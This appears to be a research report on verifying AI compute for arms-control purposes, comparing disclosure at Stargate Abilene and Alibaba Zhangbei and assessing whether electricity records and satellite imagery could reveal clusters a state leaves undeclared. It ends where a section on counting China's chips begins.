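Texas requires builders to register larger projects so that the state can check access for disabled people. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Abilene's Building 3 at 484,960 square feet, with construction from March 2025 to March 2026 and an estimated cost of $292 million. Eight such buildings would have 3.9 million square feet, which fits the city agency's figure. The estimated cost must exclude the servers, since Epoch AI estimates about $3.9 billion per building with them. The page lists Crusoe as the owner and the tenant as "Not Assigned".

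Power contracts are harder to see. In states where one utility has a monopoly, the utility usually has to ask a state commission before it builds a power plant for a data center, so a version of the deal becomes public, often with the prices blacked out. In Texas, a large customer can buy electricity under a private contract with no duty to publish it, so outsiders rely on what the parties choose to reveal. According to Floodlight, Abilene's developers circulated promotional material in May 2025 about contracts for 1.2 gigawatts by the end of that year. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that Lancium raised $600 million toward its first 1.2 gigawatts. If all 1.2 gigawatts are for the eight buildings, they average 150 megawatts each.

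### What investors learn

Companies listed on an American stock exchange have to publish audited accounts, but these cover the whole company and rarely describe individual sites. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), part of its annual report for the year to May 2026, reports $638 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned. No customer brought in 10% of Oracle's revenue that year, the level at which American accounting rules require disclosure. Oracle expects to earn only 12% of the $638 billion in the next 12 months, so a customer can sign a contract to rent one of the largest clusters in the world for years without yet appearing as a major customer.

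Companies volunteer some of the most useful numbers. In September 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it had delivered 850 MW of data center capacity company-wide in one quarter. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors the same day that six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That was 75% of the site's capacity, up from the 42% Oracle had given in June, as reported by The Next Web. The increase is about 270 MW, so roughly two-thirds of the 850 MW was probably delivered at other sites.

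It can even be unclear who owns the chips. In 2026 Oracle told investors that some customers buy the GPUs and supply them to Oracle. The prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts came to $75 billion by June, according to a later Oracle release. A declaration based on Oracle's asset register would miss the chips its customers own, unless those customers declared them.

#### Off-balance-sheet financing

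A company can also keep a data center's debt out of its own accounts. Meta did this for Hyperion, a very large site in Louisiana, through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own and finance one project. Fortune (2025) reports that the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the venture and Meta 20%, and that the structure keeps all $27 billion of debt off Meta's balance sheet. Meta leases the site back for four years at a time and has promised a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years. The venture sold its bonds privately, so it needed no public prospectus.

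Such a vehicle makes the *owner* entry ambiguous, but it did not hide the site. Meta itself announced the deal, and its annual report put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.95 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*. Its auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label for items that required especially difficult judgment. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a finance magazine, calls this a red flag.

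Bryant (2025), in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, points out that Oracle disclosed $248 billion of future lease payments only in its full quarterly report, the day after its press release and investor call. According to the filing, as quoted by TechRadar, nearly all of this is for data center and cloud capacity, on terms of 15 to 19 years. The amount was not yet on the balance sheet. An analyst can tell from this figure that Oracle has committed to a great deal of capacity, but not where the buildings are.

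These disclosures exist because Meta and Oracle are listed. If a private company used the same kind of vehicle and borrowed privately, perhaps only its lenders would see full accounts.

### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI found six sources for the total power of each building at Abilene, including cooling and other losses. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others are its own models, which estimate power from cooling equipment or the number of chips. The figures range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most consistent.

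At 147 MW each, the eight buildings total 1,176 MW. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, so about 824 MW of the total is IT power, which Epoch AI converts into 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. If the number of chips changes in proportion to power, the two ends of the range correspond to about 960,000 and 1.32 million H100-equivalents. This is good precision for an estimate by outsiders, but the gap is more than 350,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 times Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's entire Zhangbei site.

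The documents also help with dates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of Building 2 to 24 December 2025, based on a state filing that satellite images supported. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Oracle posted in April that only 200 MW was running, so Epoch AI moved its estimate for them to late May. That may still have been slightly early, because four buildings are half the site and Oracle's figure in June was 42%. Epoch AI had no company statement for Buildings 7 and 8, so it assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3. A quarter of the site's listed capacity as of November 2026 depends on that assumption.

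Company statements can also be misread. NVIDIA's "GB200" unit contains two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200" usually mean 50,000 B200s. An inspector who took the term literally would expect 100,000 chips.

### Alibaba's site at Zhangbei

Zhangbei is a county in Hebei province, north of Beijing, with plenty of wind and solar power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* uses the same format as the Abilene entry, so the two are easy to compare.

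| | Stargate Abilene | Alibaba Zhangbei |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 | 32,000 |
| IT power | 824 MW | 169 MW |
| Chips (estimated) | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | NVIDIA H20 |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Alibaba |
| User | OpenAI | Alibaba (likely) |
| Evidence for the timeline | Satellite and drone images, cooling model, company disclosures, regulatory filings | Satellite images, cooling model, chip efficiency |
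| High-resolution satellite images | 5 | 2 |
| Documents listed | Crusoe's impact report, an air permit application, a contractor's project profile | None |

The Zhangbei entry has no permit, regulatory filing or company statement about the site's power, chips or opening dates. It also has no drone images and no confirmed user. In a copy of the data at Globaia, the fields for investors, energy suppliers and builders are empty.

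Oracle's executives announced information about the Abilene site that Epoch AI had to infer from images. An image from December 2025 showed snow in some of the fans on Buildings 4 and 5, which suggested that those chillers were off and the others were running. Epoch AI then assumed that Buildings 4 to 6 were finished by 3 January 2026, and half of the site's listed compute depends on that assumption.

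The type of chip is a bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei uses the H20, which NVIDIA weakened to comply with American export controls and which has about 15% of an H100's speed at 8 bits. Globaia's copy lists 213,211 of them. If the buildings held H100s instead, 169 MW could power more than 110,000, which would provide over three times as much compute. The chillers on the roof could look the same in both cases. By contrast, OpenAI announced which NVIDIA racks Oracle was installing at Abilene.

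Documents about Zhangbei may still exist, and a researcher who read Chinese and knew the province might find some, such as an environmental assessment. Epoch AI has also tested its analysis of images against American paperwork. At a Google site in Omaha, its estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched a permit, which is some reason to trust the same method where no permit is available.

#### What listed Chinese firms disclose

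Alibaba, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, publishes audited accounts and its capital spending. In 2025 it announced a plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. China's state telecom operators, which are listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, report their computing power in exaflops. GDS and VNET, two Chinese data center companies listed in the United States, report how much capacity they have in service and how much of it customers are using.

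Alibaba's company-wide disclosures are not very different from Oracle's. No one could find the Abilene site from Oracle's audited accounts, or the Zhangbei site from Alibaba's capital spending. The difference is mostly in local records and in what executives volunteer about individual sites.

### What American records miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and knows that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. But even with satellite images, permits and a year of experience, and working mainly on the most open large market, Epoch AI still can't locate about half of the world's AI chips.

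Tenants are often unknown even when everything else about a site is clear. Epoch AI notes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from Oracle, Amazon and others, and that the arrangement for a given site is often secret. Tenants also change. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Baxtel lists Microsoft as the customer for two more buildings there. The *user* entry would therefore be weak in an American declaration too, though mostly for commercial reasons.

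404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that state and local laws differ, so some construction records are not public. When a private company builds the site, there may be no investor disclosures either. For xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Epoch AI combined satellite images with voluntary posts by Elon Musk to estimate that 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips were running.

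Many developers require local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements, Floodlight reports. Officials may then negotiate for months about a project whose customer they cannot name in public. These agreements delay disclosure more than they prevent it, because newspapers can still request records under public-records laws. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from *The Oregonian*, but gave up in 2022 and released the figures.

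#### Defense computing

The American military uses commercial compute on a large scale. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the American government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's government cloud regions, including those for secret and top-secret work. That is more than the capacity of the entire Abilene data centre campus.

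The public learns the names of the suppliers and the maximum value of the contracts, but not how many AI chips serve military users or which buildings hold them. The federal spending database leaves out classified contracts and publishes other Pentagon awards after a 90-day delay. There seems to be no public estimate of the American military's share of AI compute, just as there is none for China's.

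American rules differ in keeping secret work in separate, accredited facilities. This could help inspectors, because a commercial hall like the ones at Abilene is less likely to have a hidden classified tenant. But an inspector who asked to count the chips in a top-secret cloud region would almost certainly be refused, as at a Chinese army site. Unclassified military work can also run on shared hardware, where outsiders would not notice it.

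### System, law or attention?

Some of the contrast between Abilene and Zhangbei comes from where researchers have looked. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) appeared, the database had 13 sites, all American, with about 15% of world compute. A year later it had 96, including some in Malaysia and China. Several very large sites opened that year, but much of the increase came from more searching, since disclosure law changed little. Epoch AI also sets a lower size threshold for foreign sites to balance its coverage. More images and more Chinese-language research would probably improve the Zhangbei entry considerably.

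Disclosure law explains most of the rest, at least for the number of documents. If Hebei put its generator permits online with each machine's capacity, the Zhangbei entry would gain much of what it lacks, even though the state would still own the grid company. Outsiders would lose much of what they know about Abilene if Texas stopped publishing its permits, with no change to the state's market economy. Texas already lets large sites start with permits that need no public notice, and it is about as capitalist as other states.

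A free press matters most for completeness. The *New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. At Abilene, neighbors complained to Floodlight on camera, and former employees of the state regulator criticized it by name. People in Zhangbei would have much more to fear from talking to reporters after the Mintz and Capvision cases.

The economic system affects how much the documents prove. Abilene's developer, chip owner, contractor and regulator have different interests, so it would take a large conspiracy for their documents to agree on a false number. Agreement proves less where the state directs most of the parties, though the difference is one of degree, since companies like Didi have resisted the state. A new disclosure law could not easily make up for the parties' limited independence.

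The comparison makes the United States look more transparent than it is, because nobody has tried to hide Abilene, and its owners had investors, customers and voters to impress. A fairer match for a secret PLA cluster would be one of Amazon's top-secret regions, about which outsiders know very little. An agreement that capped compute would also give American companies a reason to disclose less. Crusoe's impact report, Oracle's remarks about individual buildings and Musk's posts could all stop at once, because no law seems to require them. The permits would continue, but they give megawatts and tons of pollutants. Linking those figures to a number of chips has mostly depended on the voluntary statements.

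## Can electricity records reveal an undeclared cluster?

A large cluster needs electricity, even if a company stops publishing its chip counts or an army keeps its building plans secret. The 100,000 H100s used as an example in earlier sections draw about 130 MW for the servers alone. Unless the operator generates that power itself, a utility delivers, meters and bills for it. A verifier with the right records could therefore find clusters that a government had left off its declaration. National and provincial totals are far too coarse for this. Individual customers' records are detailed enough, but outsiders can see almost none of them in either China or the United States.

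### The signal and its lookalikes

Most buildings use much more electricity by day than at night, but a cluster training a model draws a large, nearly constant amount of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss searching utility records for this pattern, but they point out that many other customers have it too. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they are also halls full of processors and fans. A federal count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site.

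The smaller a cluster is, the more electricity users resemble it. A 1 MW cluster, or roughly 1,000 H100s, resembles a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, while a 100 kW cluster resembles millions of ordinary businesses.

Finer measurements would help a little. Thousands of chips working on one training run start and stop together, which can make a cluster's load jump within seconds, a pattern that would be unexpected from a smelter. But a monthly bill doesn't record such jumps, and an operator can smooth them out with batteries. A cluster that answers users' questions may not have a flat load, because its use follows their waking hours. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power use what known chips are doing if a capable state wanted to disguise the work.

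Electricity records are more useful for listing suspicious sites than for identifying a cluster. Suppose a country's complete records show 2,000 customers that each draw more than 10 MW day and night. If inspectors can confirm that 1,900 of them are factories or declared data centers, they have 100 left to visit instead of every large building in the country.

After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, officials in several provinces used electricity data to look for miners who carried on. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China still had about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining in January 2022, which would draw a gigawatt or more. They based the estimate on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. If the estimate is even half right, officials with access to nearly all the country's meters either missed a great deal of computing or chose to leave it alone.

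### How much 130 MW stands out

A 130 MW cluster running at full load all year would use 1.14 terawatt-hours (TWh). China used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), so the cluster would account for about 0.01% of the total.

| Level | Electricity per year | 1.14 TWh as a share |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 0.011% |
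| An average province | 334 TWh | 0.34% |
| Internet data services in China, at the 2026 rate | 107 TWh | 1.1% |
| Electronics industry in Jiangsu province | 50 TWh | 2.3% |
| A smelter making 500,000 tonnes of aluminum | 6.75 TWh | 17% |

National monthly figures are too coarse to reveal the cluster. China used 870.9 TWh in October 2026, according to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release from the National Energy Administration (NEA), the country's energy regulator. The NEA rounds to the nearest 0.1 TWh, and the cluster would use 0.097 TWh in a 31-day month, so adding it would change the last digit by one. Household use was about 7.4 TWh lower than in October 2025, mainly because that month had been unusually hot. That drop is about 76 times what the cluster would use in a month.

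The NEA also publishes electricity use for "internet data services", which was 9.9 TWh in October, up 34.7% from a year earlier. That is an average load of 13.3 gigawatts. The official computing-power total of 2,592 EFLOPS would need about 3.8 gigawatts if all of it came from H100s, so the two figures are compatible. This is only a loose check, because a computing total twice as large would also be compatible and both figures come from the Chinese government. The electricity figure may also leave out clusters that belong to universities, factories or the army, if the grid company classifies those customers by their main business.

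Provincial figures are only slightly more useful for detecting a cluster. S&P Global reports that Jiangsu's manufacturers of computers, communications equipment and electronics used just over 50 TWh in 2025. A cluster disguised as a chip factory would add 2.3% to that, which could pass for ordinary growth. In Guizhou, one of the western data center hubs, electricity use for internet data services rose 95% in a year, so one more cluster would hardly stand out.

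The load becomes obvious at the level of a single plant. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 770 MW on average. A cluster hidden behind the smelter's meter would raise its apparent use to 15.8 megawatt-hours per tonne, which an inspector who knew the tonnage would question. But the smelter could also cut its output by 84,000 tonnes and use the spare power for the cluster. Its total electricity use would then stay the same, and the inspector would have to notice the drop in aluminum output.

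### Who holds the records in China

State Grid supplies most of China, and Southern Grid supplies five southern provinces. A separate company owned by the regional government runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia, including Hohhot and Ulanqab, where several large AI campuses are under construction. Together, these three state-owned companies meter nearly every large customer in the country. The National Energy Administration collects their figures and publishes totals by sector within about a month.

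The Chinese state also has figures for individual data centers. In January 2026, the NEA disclosed that electricity use at Huawei's cloud data center in Guizhou had risen by 56.9% in a year, S&P Global reported. The NEA gave no figure in kilowatt-hours, so analysts could not work out the site's size.

China seems to have no public register of large electricity customers or of applications to connect to the grid, so outsiders depend on fragmentary evidence, such as the environmental assessments of new substations.

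Electricity records can help reveal military sites too. An army institute can refuse to tell State Grid what a building is for, but the company still has to build a line that can carry 130 MW and make sure enough generators are running. Its engineers would know about the load, even if they didn't know that it came from chips. Electricity records are probably the best resource the Chinese government could use to find out what compute the state has.

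### What American agencies collect

The American government knows less about its data centers' electricity use than the Chinese government does about its own. Roughly 3,000 utilities sell power to American customers, and nobody adds up what they sell to data centers. Tristan Abbey, head of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, acknowledged the lack of information in Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

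Researchers must rely on estimates instead. A Harvard study estimated that 403 large American data centers use between 68 and 99 TWh a year, according to TechRadar's *Hyperscaler data centers are now using as much energy as entire US*. The team knew which sites it was studying, yet its lowest and highest estimates differ by about as much electricity as 27 clusters of 130 MW would use in a year.

Several new reporting schemes were under way by December 2026, mostly because of worries about blackouts and household bills:

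- **The EIA's surveys.** In March, the EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies. In November it proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, which is fewer than 800 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents, wants to start in 2027 and has not said whether answering will be compulsory.
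- **Utility reports.** A large energy bill known as BAAJA would require new reporting on data center load. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, describes it as having passed the Senate by late November. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on foreign coverage, says Congress passed it on 1 December and that it adds computing sites to a form the EIA already uses for its regular electricity statistics.
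- **A registry of large loads.** PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed a data center registry in July, as Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have since approved a rule that utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more. A site that size could hold about 34,000 H100s.

The first two schemes would be most useful together, because officials could compare the electricity that data centers report using with the electricity that utilities report delivering. However, BAAJA's reporting section excludes computing equipment that is merely ancillary to a facility with another main purpose, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). This gap matters for military and scientific computing because the exclusion might cover a cluster inside a weapons laboratory or a factory.

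The EIA would publish only totals from its survey, because a federal confidentiality law protects individual answers and generally limits their use to statistics. American officials could therefore hold a nearly complete list of data centers but have no legal way to give it to treaty inspectors unless Congress changed the law. Chinese officials face similar rules, but their government can lift them more easily.

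#### Connection queues

A developer that wants 130 MW from the grid has to apply for it, often years before the chips arrive. A verifier could use the queue of applications to spot a planned cluster before construction starts. But developers often apply in several places for one project and build in only one, so the queue lists far more data centers than will be built.

New rules are making speculative applications more expensive. By March 2026, utilities in 36 states had 77 special tariffs for large customers in place or pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). In Ohio, the utility AEP charges new data centers above 25 MW for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. An application that commits a company to such payments is fairly good evidence that the company means to build. Howland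 (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the Department of Energy also wants projects in PJM's region tracked continuously, so that regulators know which enter service and which shrink or disappear.

These rules don't form a national system. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the six replies differ by region and that the commission left retail service to the states. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was not among the six.

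#### The Texas audit

In 2026, on the governor's orders, ERCOT audited more than 400 data center projects. It sent their developers more than 250 questions about electricity, water, tax breaks and other topics. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects answered. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish the individual answers, including coordinates. By 3 December, only six projects had indicated they would agree.

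ERCOT attributed part of the reluctance to the coordinates and offered to publish only the county. It doesn't plan to name the projects that refuse. American companies will evidently tell a grid operator a great deal if the answers stay private, and Chinese companies that report to the NEA are in roughly the same position. The main difference is that people in Texas can find more information in air permits, tax agreements and building records.

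### Power that never passes a utility's meter

A cluster with its own power plant may not appear in utility records. On-site plants are becoming common at data centers in the United States because developers don't want to wait for a grid connection. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a Cleanview analysis that found at least 46 data centers taking this approach, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Most of that capacity must still be in the planning stage, since 56 gigawatts running all year would use about a tenth of the country's electricity.

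Many sites combine grid power with on-site generation. If the Abilene campus ran all 360 MW of its gas turbines at peak load, its grid connection would carry about 816 MW of the campus's 1,176 MW, and an analyst with perfect utility records would underestimate its power use by 31%. The Harvard study left out sites that run on their own off-grid gas plants, so its estimates have the same weakness.

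In China, large aluminum and chemical producers have run captive power plants for decades, and some also own the wires that connect the plants to their factories. A cluster on such a site could draw 130 MW without the power passing through a State Grid meter. Officials would then depend on the company's own reports, so even an honest government might not know about the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a fairly easy way to hide from this kind of monitoring at any scale.

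Generating power on site leaves other evidence, however. At about 300 grams of good coal per kilowatt-hour, a 130 MW load needs more than 900 tonnes a day, delivered by rail, road or conveyor. Gas turbines would need nearly 300 million cubic meters of gas a year and a pipeline large enough to carry it. Solar panels and batteries would avoid fuel deliveries, but the panels would cover roughly ten square kilometers. On-site generation is therefore easier to hide beside a smelter that already burns thousands of tonnes of coal a day than at a remote site with no other industry.

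### One owner or thousands

State ownership of the grid makes electricity records easier to falsify, because the power plant, the lines, the meter and the customer may all have the same owner. In the United States, the utility and the data center each have a reason to keep readings accurate, since the utility would lose money if it recorded too little and the data center would dispute a bill that was too high. Some of these incentives also exist in China, because State Grid and a state telecom operator have separate budgets and managers. But Beijing could order both companies to falsify their records, or refuse to release any records at all.

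The same concentration would make cooperation much easier. If China's leaders decided to give inspectors the hourly readings of every customer above 10 MW, they would have to instruct three companies and overrule any objection from the army. An American president who decided to do the same would need data from thousands of utilities, some owned by cities or cooperatives, and have to deal with state regulators and lawsuits. When the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines in 2024, two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it. Even with full political support, the first measured national total for American data centers is unlikely before 2027, whereas China already publishes a monthly figure for its data-services sector.

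Having a single grid owner helps a state whether it wants to prove its honesty or to cheat. If China wanted to prove its honesty, it could probably produce better records than the United States could. But inspectors won't know at the outset what a government intends, so the value of its records depends on whether inspectors can test them.

### Checking the meters

Suppose China hands over complete meter data, but someone has falsified the record for one building. The building holds the 130 MW cluster and is recorded as a warehouse that draws 20 MW, so the forger has to hide the other 110 MW.

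The substation that feeds the building has its own meter. If it sends out 400 MW, its customers' readings should add up to that, less a few megawatts lost in the lines. A gap of 110 MW would be obvious. Grid operators already compare readings in this way to find broken meters. The forger would therefore have to alter the substation's record too, then the record of the larger substation that supplies it, and so on up to a power plant. Hiding the electricity in national figures is much easier. If 4% of China's electricity is lost in transmission, the losses are about 415 TWh a year, and another 1 TWh would go unnoticed.

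A state that owned every meter could make all these records agree. Inspectors would need at least one measurement that the state did not supply, and they have several options:

- **Fuel.** A power plant that reports too little output still burns the coal. For a small captive plant, 110 MW could be most of the output, so deliveries would give it away. At a 2,000 MW station it would be only 5.5%, which outsiders would struggle to detect.
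- **Lines and transformers.** Their size puts a ceiling on the load. A 20 MW warehouse with transformers for 150 MW would look odd, though customers often reserve capacity for later. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations often sit inside buildings, which makes the transformers hard to see, but the cables still come out.
- **Heat.** Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses ends up as heat. About 80% of the power estimates that Epoch AI makes from cooling equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a true load of 130 MW, that means a range of about 93 to 182 MW. This would expose a record of 20 MW but could not disprove one of 100 MW. Thermal images from drones can also show whether the cooling is running, if the host lets inspectors fly them.
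- **Portable meters.** Inspectors could attach their own instruments to a line for a week and compare the results with the records.

These methods have worked separately in other settings, but no one seems to have published a test that combines them on meter data supplied by a government.

Inspectors would also have to decide which records to test. If one of 500 substation records is false and they test 25 at random, they have a 5% chance of choosing it. Random tests would expose a government that falsified records everywhere, but inspectors would be more likely to catch a single forgery if they started with sites where the wires or cooling equipment look too large for the reported load.

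A careful government would probably not falsify the electricity readings. It could report all 130 MW correctly but describe the building as a chemical plant, and every meter, transformer and coal delivery would match the record. Inspectors would then have to check whether the building was producing chemicals.

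## How large a cluster could stay undeclared?

Inspectors need a government's help to meter power lines and walk through suspicious buildings. Without that help, the main ways to look for an undeclared cluster are to search satellite images for buildings that give off as much heat as a data center, or to estimate how many AI chips the country has acquired and subtract the ones it declared.

Satellites would probably reveal a site in China with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding it, but they could miss a hidden site several times that size. Estimates of China's chip stock are much too rough to show whether such a hidden site exists.

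### What satellite images show

A modern AI data center produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment usually sits outdoors, on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studies sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and finds that such features are visible at 50 centimeters per pixel, though the small fans on some chillers are visible only in sharper images. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

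The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on things like the number and diameter of the fans. An analyst can measure the fans in an image, estimate the capacity of each unit and apply two formulas:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
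- Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The cooling overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

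A permit almost exactly confirmed this estimate, but the model is usually less accurate. The product specifications are consistent with a true capacity anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of it. That test overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI is more cautious in its stated margin, a factor of 1.4, which covers 80% of its estimates.

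Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings have almost no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

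#### Following a Chinese site from above

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a large campus near Hohhot through seven high-resolution images. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and colored streaks over its cooling towers showed that the fans were turning. In March 2026 a crane still stood over Building 4, but in May the building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August three buildings were running, with 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4, the actual IT power is between about 120 and 240 MW.

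Epoch AI knew where to look, however. Construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion paperwork for Building 2. Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then confirms them with images. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for China as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

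Searching a whole country is a much bigger job. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Photographing all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost at least $144 million, and probably far more at the resolution needed to count fans. A major government could afford this, or it could use its own satellites and concentrate on areas near large power lines. Free, low-resolution images can also show where land is being cleared. Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger take about two years from the first shell to full operation, so a new site would appear in many images before it opened.

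### Clymer's test

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is an attempt to automate the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, though there were only four of those (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites are too few to show that small clusters cannot be detected. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents for reliable detection rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

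A high success rate with real data centers also doesn't measure how many false alarms a program would raise. If a country had a million large buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check.

There are physical reasons to expect a limit near 10 MW, though. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

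### From megawatts to chips

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little generous for the H100 itself, since 10,000 of them draw almost 13 MW for the servers alone. The conversion is further off for other chips. Here it is for four sites in Epoch AI's database, including the Huawei campus and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, another site in Inner Mongolia:

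| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 12,400 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 5,600 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 4,800 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 1,900 |

If satellites can find anything above 10 MW, a site just below that limit could have 12,400 H100-equivalents with the latest NVIDIA chips but only 4,800 with the Huawei chips at Horinger. A side effect of export controls is that Chinese clusters are easier to find, because weaker chips need more power and cooling for the same compute. Smuggled chips are an exception, since smugglers prefer the newest models.

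### Sites that someone is hiding

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They have less evidence for this part of their analysis, and they list active concealment among the questions they have not investigated enough.

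A state can try to disguise a site or hide it completely. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other underground projects. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, because only a visit can settle the suspicions an image may raise.

Large projects also involve many people, and some of them talk. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. If these chips perform as Epoch AI assumes for the next building at Horinger, 160,000 of them are about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Unnamed people told the press about the plan before the chips were installed. But this is a commercial project, and engineers on a secret military one would have much more to lose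 by talking.

### Counting China's chips

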